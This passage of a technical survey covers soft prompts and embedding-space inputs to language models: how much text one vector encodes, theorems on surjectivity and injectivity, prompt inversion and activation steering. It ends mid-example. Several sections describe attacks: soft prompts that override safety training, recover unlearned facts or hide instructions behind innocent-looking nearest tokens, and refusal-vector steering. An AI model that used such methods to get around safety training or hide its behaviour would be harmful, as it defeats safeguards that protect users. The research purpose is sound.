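Soft prompts began as a cheap way to adapt a model to a task. The usual method, fine-tuning, changes the weights and leaves the developer with a full copy of the model for every task. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, kept the weights frozen and trained only a few vectors in front of the input. If $X$ contains the token embeddings of an input $x$, and $P$ contains the trained vectors, the model receives $P$ followed by $X$. Training minimizes the loss

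$$\ell(P) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid P, X)$$

over a set of examples, where $y$ is the correct answer to $x$. At each step, one forward and one backward pass through the network show how the loss would respond to a small change in each number in $P$. The optimizer then moves all of these numbers a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Lester and colleagues tested soft prompts on T5, a family of Google models with up to 11 billion weights, using SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. On the largest model, a soft prompt of 100 vectors matched fine-tuning with over 20,000 times fewer trained parameters. Even one vector gave strong results on that model, though most of the smaller models needed more vectors.

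Finding a good hard prompt is more difficult because the choices are discrete. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 3.5 × 10²⁵ prompts of five tokens, and testing one gives little information about the others. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) explains that the vectors in a soft prompt don't have to match any token, so the search is continuous and can use gradient descent.

The same freedom lets the vectors move away from the token embeddings. Suppose again that the vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings −1 and +1, and that the loss at $x$ is $(x - 0.3)^2$. Starting at +1 with a step size of 0.25, gradient descent moves to 0.65, then to 0.475, and approaches 0.3, where the loss is zero. The tokens have losses of 1.69 and 0.49. The loss doesn't include a penalty for distance from a token, so gradient descent doesn't return the vector to one. The vector can also leave the convex hull,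 which here is the interval from −1 to +1, as it would if the loss were lowest at 3. A certificate for the hull therefore covers only the soft prompts that lie in it.

### What trained soft prompts look like

Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries closest to each trained vector. The five nearest were often related words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", while random vectors didn't show this pattern. For a soft prompt trained on yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of them on nature or science, the nearest entries often included "science" and "technology". But the nearest tokens, read in order, didn't form a readable instruction.

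*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that replacing each vector in a soft prompt with its nearest token produces gibberish and loses the whole improvement in performance. The paper points out that token embeddings are sparse in a very large space, so a soft prompt will probably be far from all of them. The model is also never trained on the points between token embeddings, so it may behave erratically there. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) reports that soft prompts occupy separate regions of embedding space and are more sensitive than text to changes in direction.

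Soft prompts may also affect the network differently from text prompts. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) found that text prompts noticeably changed a model's sentence representations around layer 12, but soft prompts left the earlier layers almost unchanged and acted mainly in later ones. An explanation of how a model follows written instructions may therefore not apply to soft prompts, even when both lead to the same answers.

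### How much fits into one position

Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and uses embedding vectors of 4,096 numbers. Choosing one token conveys at most log₂ 128,256, or about 17 bits. If each number in a vector takes up 16 bits, the vector can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, enough to specify about 3,860 tokens.

A computer can also store only finitely many vectors. Each takes up 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ of them, or about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸. In principle, one could prove a claim about all of them by running the model on each, as with token sequences. In practice, there are far too many to try even in one position, whereas trying all 128,256 tokens in one position is easy.

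The number of possible inputs also limits the number of possible outputs. If the software always picks the most probable next token, each one-token prompt leads to one fixed answer, so the 128,256 possible one-token prompts can produce at most 128,256 different answers, whatever the model's weights are. The corresponding limit for a single vector is so high that it rules out almost nothing, so experiments are needed to find out how much control a vector gives.

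### A whole text from one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how long a text a model could reproduce from a single vector. They froze the model, put a separate trainable vector in front of each text, and adjusted that vector for up to 5,000 steps to make each token as probable as possible.

The texts came from three sources. One was a collection of old books, which the models had probably seen in training. Another was fan fiction published after October 2024, which they could not have seen. The third was words drawn at random from a list of 100,000, so that knowledge of grammar and meaning would help little. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

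| Source | Longest text, in tokens | Bits supplied by the vector | Share of the 65,536 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 4,866 | 7.4% |
| Fan fiction | 1,568 | 4,769 | 7.3% |
| Random words | 792 | 4,541 | 6.9% |

Kuratov and colleagues measured the bits supplied by the vector as a reduction in the model's uncertainty. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, the token costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with a probability of one half costs one bit, and a token that the model is sure of costs nothing. Adding up these costs for a whole text, with and without the vector, gives the information gain

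$$C = H_{\text{without}} - H_{\text{with}}$$

The gain was nearly the same for all three sources, although the longest texts differed in length by a factor of two. A vector seems to supply a roughly fixed amount of information, so the text can be longer when the model can predict much of it without the vector. The similar results for books and fan fiction suggest that memorization of the books didn't explain the effect. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Sixteen vectors were enough for Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, to reproduce 7,168 tokens.

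Kuratov and colleagues describe the last row as nearly 800 random tokens, but they drew whole words at random, many of which take up several tokens. Once a word has begun, its remaining tokens are easier to predict. The researchers acknowledge that drawing whole words may slightly overstate the capacity.

### Why 99% accuracy is not enough

A bigger problem is that the study counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens when given the correct earlier tokens for each prediction. A deployed model has to continue from its own output, so one mistake can make everything after it wrong.

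In *Progressive Cramming* (2026), Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues repeated the experiment and let the model write freely. On texts of 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.96% of tokens correctly when given the correct earlier ones. When it wrote freely, its accuracy averaged about 40% and varied widely between texts. With imperfect vectors, the model tended to go wrong at the first or second token and then continue from that error.

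Tarasov and colleagues then trained vectors in stages, starting with the first token of a text and adding the next only after the model had reproduced everything so far without error. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens without a mistake, with a standard deviation of 380. A variant of the optimization raised the average to 1,697. The 2025 result thus overstated how reliably its vectors worked but was about right on how much text a vector can hold. In a separate study, *Memory Tokens* (2025), the same model reconstructed each test text of around 200 tokens from a single vector.

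Newer models don't necessarily have higher capacity. Qwen3-8B, which has about as many weights as Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 774 tokens, and the smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 512. Tarasov and colleagues also cut models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them. Capacity mostly increased with the number of layers kept, so capacity depends on the network that processes the vector as well as on the vector's size.

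### Damage, and many different solutions

A vector that reproduces a text perfectly is a poor substitute for the text. Tarasov and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations. The model normally scored 61.9%, but it scored 40.8% when they put a vector trained on the opening text in front of that same text, even though the text still contained all the information. On a benchmark where the model had to write its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero.

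A random vector in the same position did little harm on that second benchmark, so an embedding is not disruptive just because it is unreachable. A claim about all of embedding space could hold in millions of tests on random vectors and still be false for a vector that an optimizer finds within minutes.

The harm came from attention to the vector in the early layers. When Tarasov and colleagues blocked that attention in only the first several layers, the HellaSwag score returned to normal, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. The late layers attended to the vector most but had little effect on either result. By contrast, *The Geometry of Prompting* reported effects in late layers, though its soft prompts encoded a task rather than a text.

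Many different vectors can produce the same text. Kuratov and colleagues trained 32 vectors for one text from different random starting points. The vectors were hardly more similar to each other than to vectors for other texts, and the model made errors somewhere along every straight line between them. Tarasov and colleagues found that equally good vectors can be nearly at right angles even when training starts from the same point. A verifier that removes a small region around one bad vector will therefore probably leave others with the same effect elsewhere in the domain.

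### Control per position and control per bit

Vectors give far more control per position than tokens, but they also contain far more bits. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) compared the two on small models of the time. The activations are the vectors immediately after the embedding lookup, so changing them means choosing points in embedding space. For each test, Fort drew a random sequence of target tokens and optimized the first $a$ input vectors to make the model output exactly that sequence.

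The longest sequence that this achieved in half of the attempts grew in proportion to $a$:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one input vector can determine. It was about 24 for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights, and about 128 for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion. For Pythia-70M, Fort also tried replacing tokens, testing every vocabulary entry at one position and keeping the best before moving to the next. With this search, it took about eight input tokens on average to determine one output token.

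To compare the methods fairly, Fort divided the number of bits in the input by the number of output bits the input determined. A Pythia-70M vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. It determined 24.2 tokens of 15.6 bits each, or about 378 bits.

| Pythia-70M | Choosing vectors | Choosing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bits in one input position | 8,192 | 15.6 |
| Output tokens determined by one position | 24.2 | 0.12 |
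| Input bits needed per output bit | 21.7 | 8.3 |

One vector gave about 200 times as much control as one token, but each bit of a token gave 2.6 times as much control as each bit of a vector. Fort considers the figures in the last row close, given how different the methods are, and concludes that the strength of an attack depends mostly on how many bits the attacker controls. On this view, tokenization protects a model mainly by giving attackers fewer bits to control.

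The comparison rests on one very small model, and both searches could have missed better solutions. The figure for vectors also assumes that the model uses all 16 bits in each number, which Fort doubts. Still, later results for a much larger model fit the pattern. In the random-word tests on Llama-3.1-8B, 65,536 bits of input produced about 4,541 bits of output, a ratio of about 14 to 1. For the Pythia models, the ratio ranged from 15 to 25.

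If the number of bits is what matters, a vector has an advantage over a token at the same position, but not over a long enough text prompt. About 3,860 tokens of text contain as many bits as one Llama vector, and commercial models accept far longer prompts. Fort tested token replacement only for targets of up to four tokens, so these experiments don't show how far text can control a model's output.

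### Vectors that spell an unrelated text

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that rounding a soft prompt to its nearest tokens can be a badly misleading way to find out what it does. They hypothesize that for any text, there is a soft prompt of the same length whose nearest tokens spell that text and which performs an unrelated task almost as well as the best soft prompt of that length.

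To find such prompts, they started from the embeddings $E$ of the chosen text and added a penalty for moving away from it:

$$\ell(P) + \gamma\,\frac{\|P - E\|^2}{L}$$

Here $\ell(P)$ is the loss on the task, $L$ is the number of positions, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary soft-prompt training. A very large $\gamma$ keeps the vectors at the chosen text, so the prompt performs poorly on the task. Khashabi and colleagues mostly used $\gamma = 0.01$.

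They tested 62 texts on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a training dataset. The table gives averages over all 62. The last column shows how well the words spelled by the nearest tokens match the chosen text, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty | Match with the chosen text |
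|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| Types of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

In one case, the tokens nearest to a soft prompt's vectors exactly spelled out an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, but the soft prompt made GPT-2 sort news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy. In another, the nearest tokens were a line of computer code, but the soft prompt made the model rate film reviews. Soft prompts whose nearest tokens correctly described their task did no better than those whose nearest tokens spelled out something irrelevant.

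The experiments support the hypothesis but do not prove it for every text. With texts of four tokens, the match fell below 60, presumably because four vectors near fixed tokens leave too little freedom. With 14 or more tokens, the match was nearly perfect and accuracy dropped very little. Larger versions of GPT-2 lost less accuracy than smaller ones.

Khashabi and colleagues prove that infinitely many vectors round to each token. If a token's nearest neighbor is at distance $r$, any vector within $r/2$ of the token is closer to it than to any other token, so a whole ball of vectors rounds to it. The proof assumes an ordinary measure of distance, but the experiments chose the token with the largest dot product, for which the proof doesn't hold in general. If a token's embedding is a weighted average of other tokens' embeddings, its dot product can never be larger than every other token's,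 for the same reason that some tokens can never rank first in a model's output.

The experiments show that vectors close to an innocent text can make a model perform an entirely different task. If a ball around that text is large enough to contain such a vector, a verifier can't prove that the model's behaviour stays the same throughout the ball, even if the ball contains no other text.

### What the nearest tokens can show

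If every vector in a prompt exactly equals a token's embedding, the tokens describe the input completely. Otherwise, the nearest tokens can only be used to guess what the soft prompt does. Related words can be a useful clue, as with the science questions, but readable, harmless text is no evidence that the soft prompt is harmless. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and shows customers its nearest tokens. Those tokens could spell out a fair instruction while the vectors make the model discriminate against a minority.

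Rounding is more useful for checking a counterexample. If a search of embedding space finds vectors that violate a claim, a researcher can round them to tokens and run the model on the result. If the tokens also violate the claim, it is false for token sequences too. If they don't, some other sequence still might. So although rounding destroyed the whole effect in the tests in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, those tests don't rule out that some other text has the same effect.

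Some developers use soft prompts to hide instructions, because someone who obtains the vectors can't easily convert them back into text. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) replaces a company's written instructions to a chatbot with a soft prompt that has the same function. Such a chatbot receives unreachable embeddings in every conversation, so a certificate for all token sequences wouldn't cover it, even though every user types ordinary text. A certificate that did cover it would need a domain in which the fixed soft prompt comes before each permitted message.

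### Overriding safety training

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) found that soft prompts could override this training in four open-weight models with about 7 billion weights each. For nearly every harmful request in their collection, at least one attempt produced an answer without a refusal. Some soft prompts also worked on requests that were not used to optimize them. The study counted an attempt as a success if the answer contained no typical refusal phrase, so a useless answer could count. However, a separate classifier also rated answers from most of the models as significantly more toxic.

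For these models, the claim that no input vectors override the safety training is false. The soft prompts don't show whether text can override it, because they correspond to no token sequence. Text-only attacks, such as the suffixes Kumar and colleagues wanted to defend against, have also succeeded against chatbots, but these are separate evidence.

Schwinn and colleagues also studied unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. In one model the target was the Harry Potter books, and in others it was facts about fictitious subjects. Soft prompts recovered considerably more of this information than direct questions did.

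Such a result needs careful interpretation, because a single vector can hold over a thousand tokens of text. If an optimizer is given the answer, it can put the answer into the soft prompt, and the model's output is then not evidence of what the weights contain. Schwinn and colleagues avoided this in the Harry Potter tests by optimizing for replies that did not include the answers, so the facts must have come from the model. They also found that sampling many answers to ordinary questions could recover supposedly forgotten facts, so to that extent unlearning had failed for text as well as for embeddings.

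Changes to input vectors can also make a model safer. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that adjusting a prompt's embeddings can steer the model without changing the user's text. Saglam and Kalogerias had already used this approach to make models without safety training produce less toxic text. It was less clear whether the approach also works for models with safety training, and the 2026 paper gives reasons why it may not carry over easily.

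## Which outputs and internal states each domain can reach

An optimizer can prove that an effect is possible in embedding space by finding a soft prompt that produces it, but a failed search may have been too weak. Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 avoid this problem because they describe, without any search, what a whole domain can or cannot produce.

### Injective and surjective functions

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. It is surjective if every possible output comes from at least one input. Both properties depend on the domain. The function $2x$ can equal any real number if $x$ can be any real number, but it never equals 3 if $x$ has to be a whole number. The function $(x - 0.1)^2$ is not injective on the real numbers, because it equals 1 at both −0.9 and 1.1. It is injective on the whole numbers, because two different inputs give the same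 value only if they add up to 0.2.

Token sequences are like the whole numbers here, and embedding space is like the real numbers. If a language model is surjective over a domain, someone who can choose any input from that domain can produce any output. If it is injective, the output uniquely determines the input.

### Why free input vectors can produce any output vector

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that a transformer can produce any output vectors if its input vectors can take any values. The proof relies on the way most modern transformers update the vector at each position. An attention step or MLP receives a normalized copy of the vector, and the model adds the result to the original. If $N$ is the normalization and $f$ is the attention step or MLP, the update is

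$$g(x) = x + f(N(x))$$

Normalization rescales every vector to a standard size, so $N(x)$ stays within a bounded region however large $x$ is. Since $f$ is continuous, the length of $f(N(x))$ never exceeds some number $M$, and the update moves a vector by at most $M$.

In one dimension, this is enough to prove the result. Suppose the added term always lies between −2 and 2, and the desired output is 10. At $x = 8$ the output is at most 10, and at $x = 12$ it is at least 10. The output changes continuously, so it equals 10 for some $x$ between 8 and 12.

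In more dimensions, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous function from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. For a desired output $y$, define

$$F(x) = y - f(N(x))$$

The length of $F(x)$ is at most $\|y\| + M$, so $F$ maps the ball of radius $\|y\| + M + 1$ into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, the ball contains a point $x^*$ with $F(x^*) = x^*$. Then $x^* = y - f(N(x^*))$, so $g(x^*) = y$.

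The same proof covers a sequence if one treats the vectors at all positions as one long vector. One can extend it to a stack of layers by working backwards from the chosen output. Some input makes the last MLP step produce that output, and that input becomes the target for the attention step before it, and so on back to the first layer.

Jiang and Haghtalab show that, without the original vector added to the output, neither softmax attention nor a two-layer MLP is surjective in general. For example, if all the weights leading to one output of a ReLU MLP are positive, that output cannot fall below its constant term.

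The proof holds for any weights, so training cannot remove the property. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that, at least in theory, safety training cannot prevent such a model from producing harmful outputs. They take this as further evidence that developers should not rely on safety training without also filtering the model's outputs.

The test by Grivas and colleagues can find a final activation that ranks token X first, but not an input that leads to it. The theorem also shows that such an input always exists in embedding space. Only the last vector needs to be free, even if ordinary text fills all the earlier positions, because the layers still move that vector by a bounded amount and the same proof applies to it alone.

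The claim "token X never has the highest probability" is therefore false over all of embedding space if any final activation would give X the highest probability. This assumes that the output matrix directly follows the last layer. Many models normalize the activation once more before applying that matrix, which limits the possible activations and could make the claim true for some tokens.

### Limits of the surjectivity theorem

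The theorem assumes that input vectors can be arbitrarily large. If all the layers together move a vector by at most $C$, the input that produces $y$ must lie within $C$ of $y$. When $y$ has a much larger norm than any token embedding, that input lies outside the convex hull of the token embeddings. The theorem therefore doesn't hold on the hull or a small ball, so it doesn't rule out certificates for these domains.

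The theorem also doesn't apply to text. Jiang and Haghtalab assume direct control over the input vectors, which users of a deployed model usually don't have. Token sequences up to a length limit can produce only finitely many output vectors, so a model limited to these inputs is never surjective.

Nor does the theorem cover the way a chatbot writes an answer. It concerns the outputs at all positions in a single pass, with a freely chosen input vector at each position. A chatbot's own output determines its input after the end of the prompt. To study this, Jiang and Haghtalab considered a model that receives its first output vector $b_1$ as the next input. The second output vector $b_2$ then satisfies

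$$\|b_2 - b_1\| \le C$$

so the model can never produce two vectors that are farther apart, whatever its weights are. A real chatbot picks a token after computing $b_1$ and feeds back that token's embedding, which means that $b_2$ lies within $C$ of a token embedding. These bounds rule out some pairs of vectors, but they don't show that any particular text is impossible to elicit.

Jiang and Haghtalab tested the single-pass result on GPT-2. They optimized the first input vector until the output at that position gave the first token of a chosen sentence, then did the same for the second position, and so on. This works because each output depends only on the inputs up to its own position. They used 20 sentences of up to 37 words from New York Times articles published in 2025, and 25 strings of up to 50 random words. The method succeeded in all 45 cases and took about ten seconds per token.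 GPT-2's training data could not have included the articles, so a model's ability to output a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence was in its training data.

This is a weak form of control because it uses a separate optimized vector for every output token, while some soft prompts produce over a thousand tokens from a single vector. The attacker must also know the sentence in advance. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that even a function that returns its input unchanged is surjective, though nobody learns anything new from it. They see more danger in forcing the model to begin with a known phrase such as "Sure, the answer is", because it may then continue with information that the attacker lacks. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right input, and finding it may be intractable in the worst case.

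### Different prompts give different internal states

Surjectivity fails for token sequences, but injectivity almost always holds. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position of the final layer. The model computes the next-token probabilities from this vector.

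The proof fixes two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and treats the model's weights $\theta$ as the variable. Let $r(s; \theta)$ be the final vector for prompt $s$. The squared distance between the two final vectors is

$$h(\theta) = \|r(s; \theta) - r(s'; \theta)\|^2$$

A real-analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point. The function $h$ is real-analytic if the model's activation function is, because the transformer's other operations are additions, multiplications, exponentials and similarly smooth operations. GELU, a common activation function, is real-analytic, but ReLU is not.

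A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. For example, $w_1 - w_2$ is zero only on a line in the plane, and a point chosen at random from a square lands on that line with probability zero. This can fail for functions that are not real-analytic, such as ReLU, which is zero for all negative numbers but not for positive ones.

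One set of weights for which the prompts give different vectors is enough to show that $h$ is not zero everywhere. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can switch off all the layers and give those two tokens different embeddings, since the final vector is then the last token's embedding plus its position vector. If the prompts differ only earlier, a single attention head can carry information about the first difference to the last position.

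There are finitely many pairs of prompts up to a length limit, so the weights that make at least one pair collide form a set of measure zero. Developers choose the initial weights at random and therefore almost surely avoid this set. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that the weights almost surely remain outside it after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, because a step cannot map a region of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

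"Almost surely" refers to the random choice of initial weights, so the theorem doesn't prove that any particular trained model is injective. A developer could deliberately make a model non-injective by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and code, and compared all roughly five billion pairs. The table shows the smallest distance between any two last-position vectors for four of the models. They would have counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision.

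| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

They also took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest to those of other prompts and appended every vocabulary entry to each. For Gemma 3-1B, none of the more than 343 billion resulting pairs collided. Storing each weight in four or eight bits didn't cause collisions either, and it increased the smallest distance in all three models where they compared it.

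These tests cover a tiny share of all prompts, and if Llama-3.1-8B stores its final vector as 16-bit numbers, some different long prompts must give exactly the same vector. Such a vector holds only as many bits as about 3,860 tokens, and the model accepts prompts many times as long, so there are more prompts than possible vectors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes real numbers with unlimited precision, but it means the theorem's conclusion cannot hold for every prompt on an actual computer.

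In exact arithmetic, the two domains have opposite properties:

| | Token sequences | All of embedding space |
|---|---|---|
| Different inputs give different vectors at the last position | Almost surely | No, with two or more positions |
| Some input produces any chosen output vectors in a single pass | No | Yes |

Injectivity fails in embedding space because two input vectors contain twice as many numbers as one output vector, and no continuous function can map the larger space to the smaller one without giving two different inputs the same output. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore recommend treating language models as functions of token sequences rather than embeddings.

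### Recovering a prompt from its internal states

Different prompts give different states, so a prompt's states identify it. Nikolaou and colleagues developed an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the vectors at all positions of one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries vocabulary entries until one reproduces that vector. It keeps that token and searches for the second token in the same way, then the next, until it has the whole prompt. Recovering a 20-token prompt from GPT-2, which has 50,257 vocabulary entries, takes at most about a million trials, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

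SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On GPT-2, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, taking 28 seconds each on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. It also tolerates errors in the states, as long as each error is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors that any two candidate tokens would produce. Recovering a prompt from only the last vector is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to later work.

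The results differ when the search moves through embedding space and picks a token only at the end. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tested this approach on GPT-2 in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. They optimized a free input vector until the model's output state matched the target, then tested the tokens nearest to that vector. In some cases the free vector reproduced the state almost perfectly, but the method still picked the wrong token. With 2,000 candidate tokens per position, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Doubling the optimization steps and testing 10,000 candidates raised this to 97.5%. The correct token was usually close to the free vector, but not always among the very nearest.

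SIPIT can also test whether any prompt of a given length produces a given set of states. In exact arithmetic, if no vocabulary entry reproduces the first vector, no such prompt exists.

### Steered states that no prompt produces

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it runs. Researchers often compute this vector by running two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one set's average activation from the other's. A refusal vector, for example, can be used to make a chatbot answer requests it would normally refuse. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) asked whether any prompt could produce the same internal states as steering.

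At position $i$ of the steered layer, the model computes

$$\tilde r_i = F(\tilde r_{<i}, s_i) + \lambda v$$

where $F$ is the normal computation from the earlier states and the current token, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Prompts up to a length limit can produce only finitely many states, which are isolated points in a continuous space. A shifted state will miss all of them unless there is an exact coincidence.

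Mishra and colleagues prove that such a coincidence has probability zero for a random steering vector. The usual steering vector, computed from two contrasting sets of prompts, is harder to handle because it depends on the same weights as the states. If each set contained one prompt, adding the difference between their states to one state would give exactly the other. The theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each set, and the proof also assumes that their lengths and tokens vary. Under these conditions, the distance between a steered state and a prompt's state is again a real-analytic function of the weights that isn't zero everywhere. They also prove that if a steering vector is chosen to produce a match at one position, the states almost surely differ at the next.

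None of these theorems covers soft prompts. The surjectivity result implies that some input vectors in embedding space do produce the steered states, even though no token sequence does. For one pass over a fixed text, the layers up to the point of steering can produce any combination of vectors across the positions, including the steered ones. The later layers then behave exactly as they would under steering.

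Mishra and colleagues tested three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the largest with about a billion weights. They steered the models with a refusal vector and a vector for an "evil" personality, using ten prompts for each vector. SIPIT recovered the prompts from the unsteered states, but with the steered states it failed at the first token in every case. When they used the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model gave it an ordinary answer.

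They also checked whether a longer prompt could bring the states closer. They placed up to 64 examples of harmful questions with answers before the request. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model often complied, but its states were farther from the steered states than with no examples.

The theorems assume exact arithmetic and don't cover quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory. Mishra and colleagues got similar experimental results with a Llama model quantized to four bits, but they leave the theory for later work. They also leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered state.

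### Exact matches and near matches

A prompt can have the same effect as a steered state without matching it exactly, so the lack of an exact match is weak evidence about behaviour. The theorem for random steering vectors holds for any nonzero strength, including strengths far too small to affect the model's answers. At such a strength, no prompt matches the shifted state, even though the original prompt leads to the same text.

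The failure at the first token is weak evidence for the same reason. The first position has only one possible state per vocabulary entry, so nearly any change to the state there would make SIPIT fail. The measured distances are more informative, since the steered states were well away from the states of all tokens tested. But SIPIT considers only prompts of the same length, and after the first position it tests each token only as a continuation of the tokens already chosen.

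How close a state has to be depends on the model's margin. Suppose a steered state $h$ in the last layer gives token $i$ a score that is $m$ higher than that of token $j$, and that these tokens have output weight vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$. If a prompt produces the state $h'$ instead, the difference in scores is still at least

$$m - \|w_i - w_j\| \, \|h' - h\|$$

Token $i$ therefore still scores higher than $j$ as long as $h'$ is within $m / \|w_i - w_j\|$ of $h$. With a margin of 3 and weight vectors 1.5 apart, $h'$ must be less than 2 away from $h$. A prompt that meets this condition for every other token $j$ gives the same next token as steering. For a longer answer, the condition has to hold at each step.

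A count of prompts shows when near matches for every state are impossible. Suppose that every point in a ball of radius $R$ must lie within $\varepsilon$ of some prompt's state. In $d$ dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to the $d$-th power of its radius, so the number of prompts must be at least

$$\left(\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, where $d = 4{,}096$, coming within a tenth of the radius $R$ of every point in the ball takes at least 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ prompts, which requires lengths of about 800 tokens or more. There are only about 10⁵¹¹ prompts of 100 tokens, so some points in the ball are at least $0.75R$ away from every state those prompts produce. The count doesn't show whether long prompts come close to every point, because their states could all lie in a small part of the ball.

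Counting is also weaker evidence against exact matches on a real computer. The state at one position has a finite number of bits, so there are far more long prompts than possible states. The argument that finitely many prompts cannot fill a continuous space therefore doesn't rule out a prompt that produces a given steered state, though the count doesn't show that such a prompt exists. Counting is stronger evidence against matching the states at every position of a prompt of the same length, because each token supplies far fewer bits than a state contains.

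### The same behaviour through different states

A model can also produce the same text from a different internal state. Mishra and colleagues put a steered answer into the prompt and told the Llama model to copy it. The model reproduced the answer word for word, but its activations didn't match the steered ones. The prompt had to contain the whole answer, so an attacker would gain no new information this way.

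They also trained soft prompts of 1 to 15 vectors to reproduce the steered answers, but this failed. Kuratov and colleagues had made a Llama model of the same size reproduce over 7,000 tokens with 16 vectors, so the failure probably reflects the optimization method more than a limit of embedding space. The same could be true of the failed searches for text prompts.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the injectivity result from internal states to exact output probabilities, so that two different system prompts almost surely give different probabilities for at least some responses. But different prompts can still lead to almost identical behavior. One prompt might give a word a probability of 0.90 and another 0.91, and a chatbot that always picks the most probable word would write it in both cases.

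Hu and colleagues demonstrated this with a model told to love a certain animal. They had it write 10,000 number sequences and tried to work out its instructions from the numbers alone. They trained a soft prompt on the sequences, then asked the model to state its system prompt in words and kept the sentences that best fitted the data. The recovered text named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The model showed the preference in 88% of its answers with the recovered prompts, 98% with the original instructions and 4% with no instructions. The method turned embeddings that no token sequence can produce into a text prompt with a similar effect, which rounding to the nearest tokens usually fails to do.

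They also applied the method to data from a model that had acquired its trait through steering. The method still found text prompts that expressed the trait, though less reliably. This is direct evidence that text can sometimes approximate a steered behaviour, even though almost surely no text reproduces the steered states.

Other researchers also compare states by similarity instead of exact match. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examines whether a prompt brings back behaviour from a model's fine-tuning. It compares the states that different system prompts produce just before the model answers and averages the similarity over many questions. It then measures the behaviour on separate questions, so that shared wording cannot explain the correlation between similarity and behaviour.

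Mishra and colleagues rightly warn that success with steering doesn't show that a prompt would also succeed, but their theorems don't show that every prompt would fail. The theorems exclude only the exact points that steering reaches, while the states that lead a model to answer a harmful request fill whole regions of the state space. Proving that no prompt has the same effect as steering would require showing that no prompt's state falls in those regions.

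## What robustness in one domain shows about the other

A proof that no input vector in some region makes a model comply with a harmful request also covers every token sequence whose embeddings lie in that region. If a search of the region merely fails to find such a vector, a token sequence there could still make the model comply, because the search may have missed it.

This can happen even with a single number as the input. Suppose that a request has the embedding 0, another token has the embedding −1, and the model complies wherever the score

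$$h(x) = 0.2x + 0.7x^2 - 0.4x^3$$

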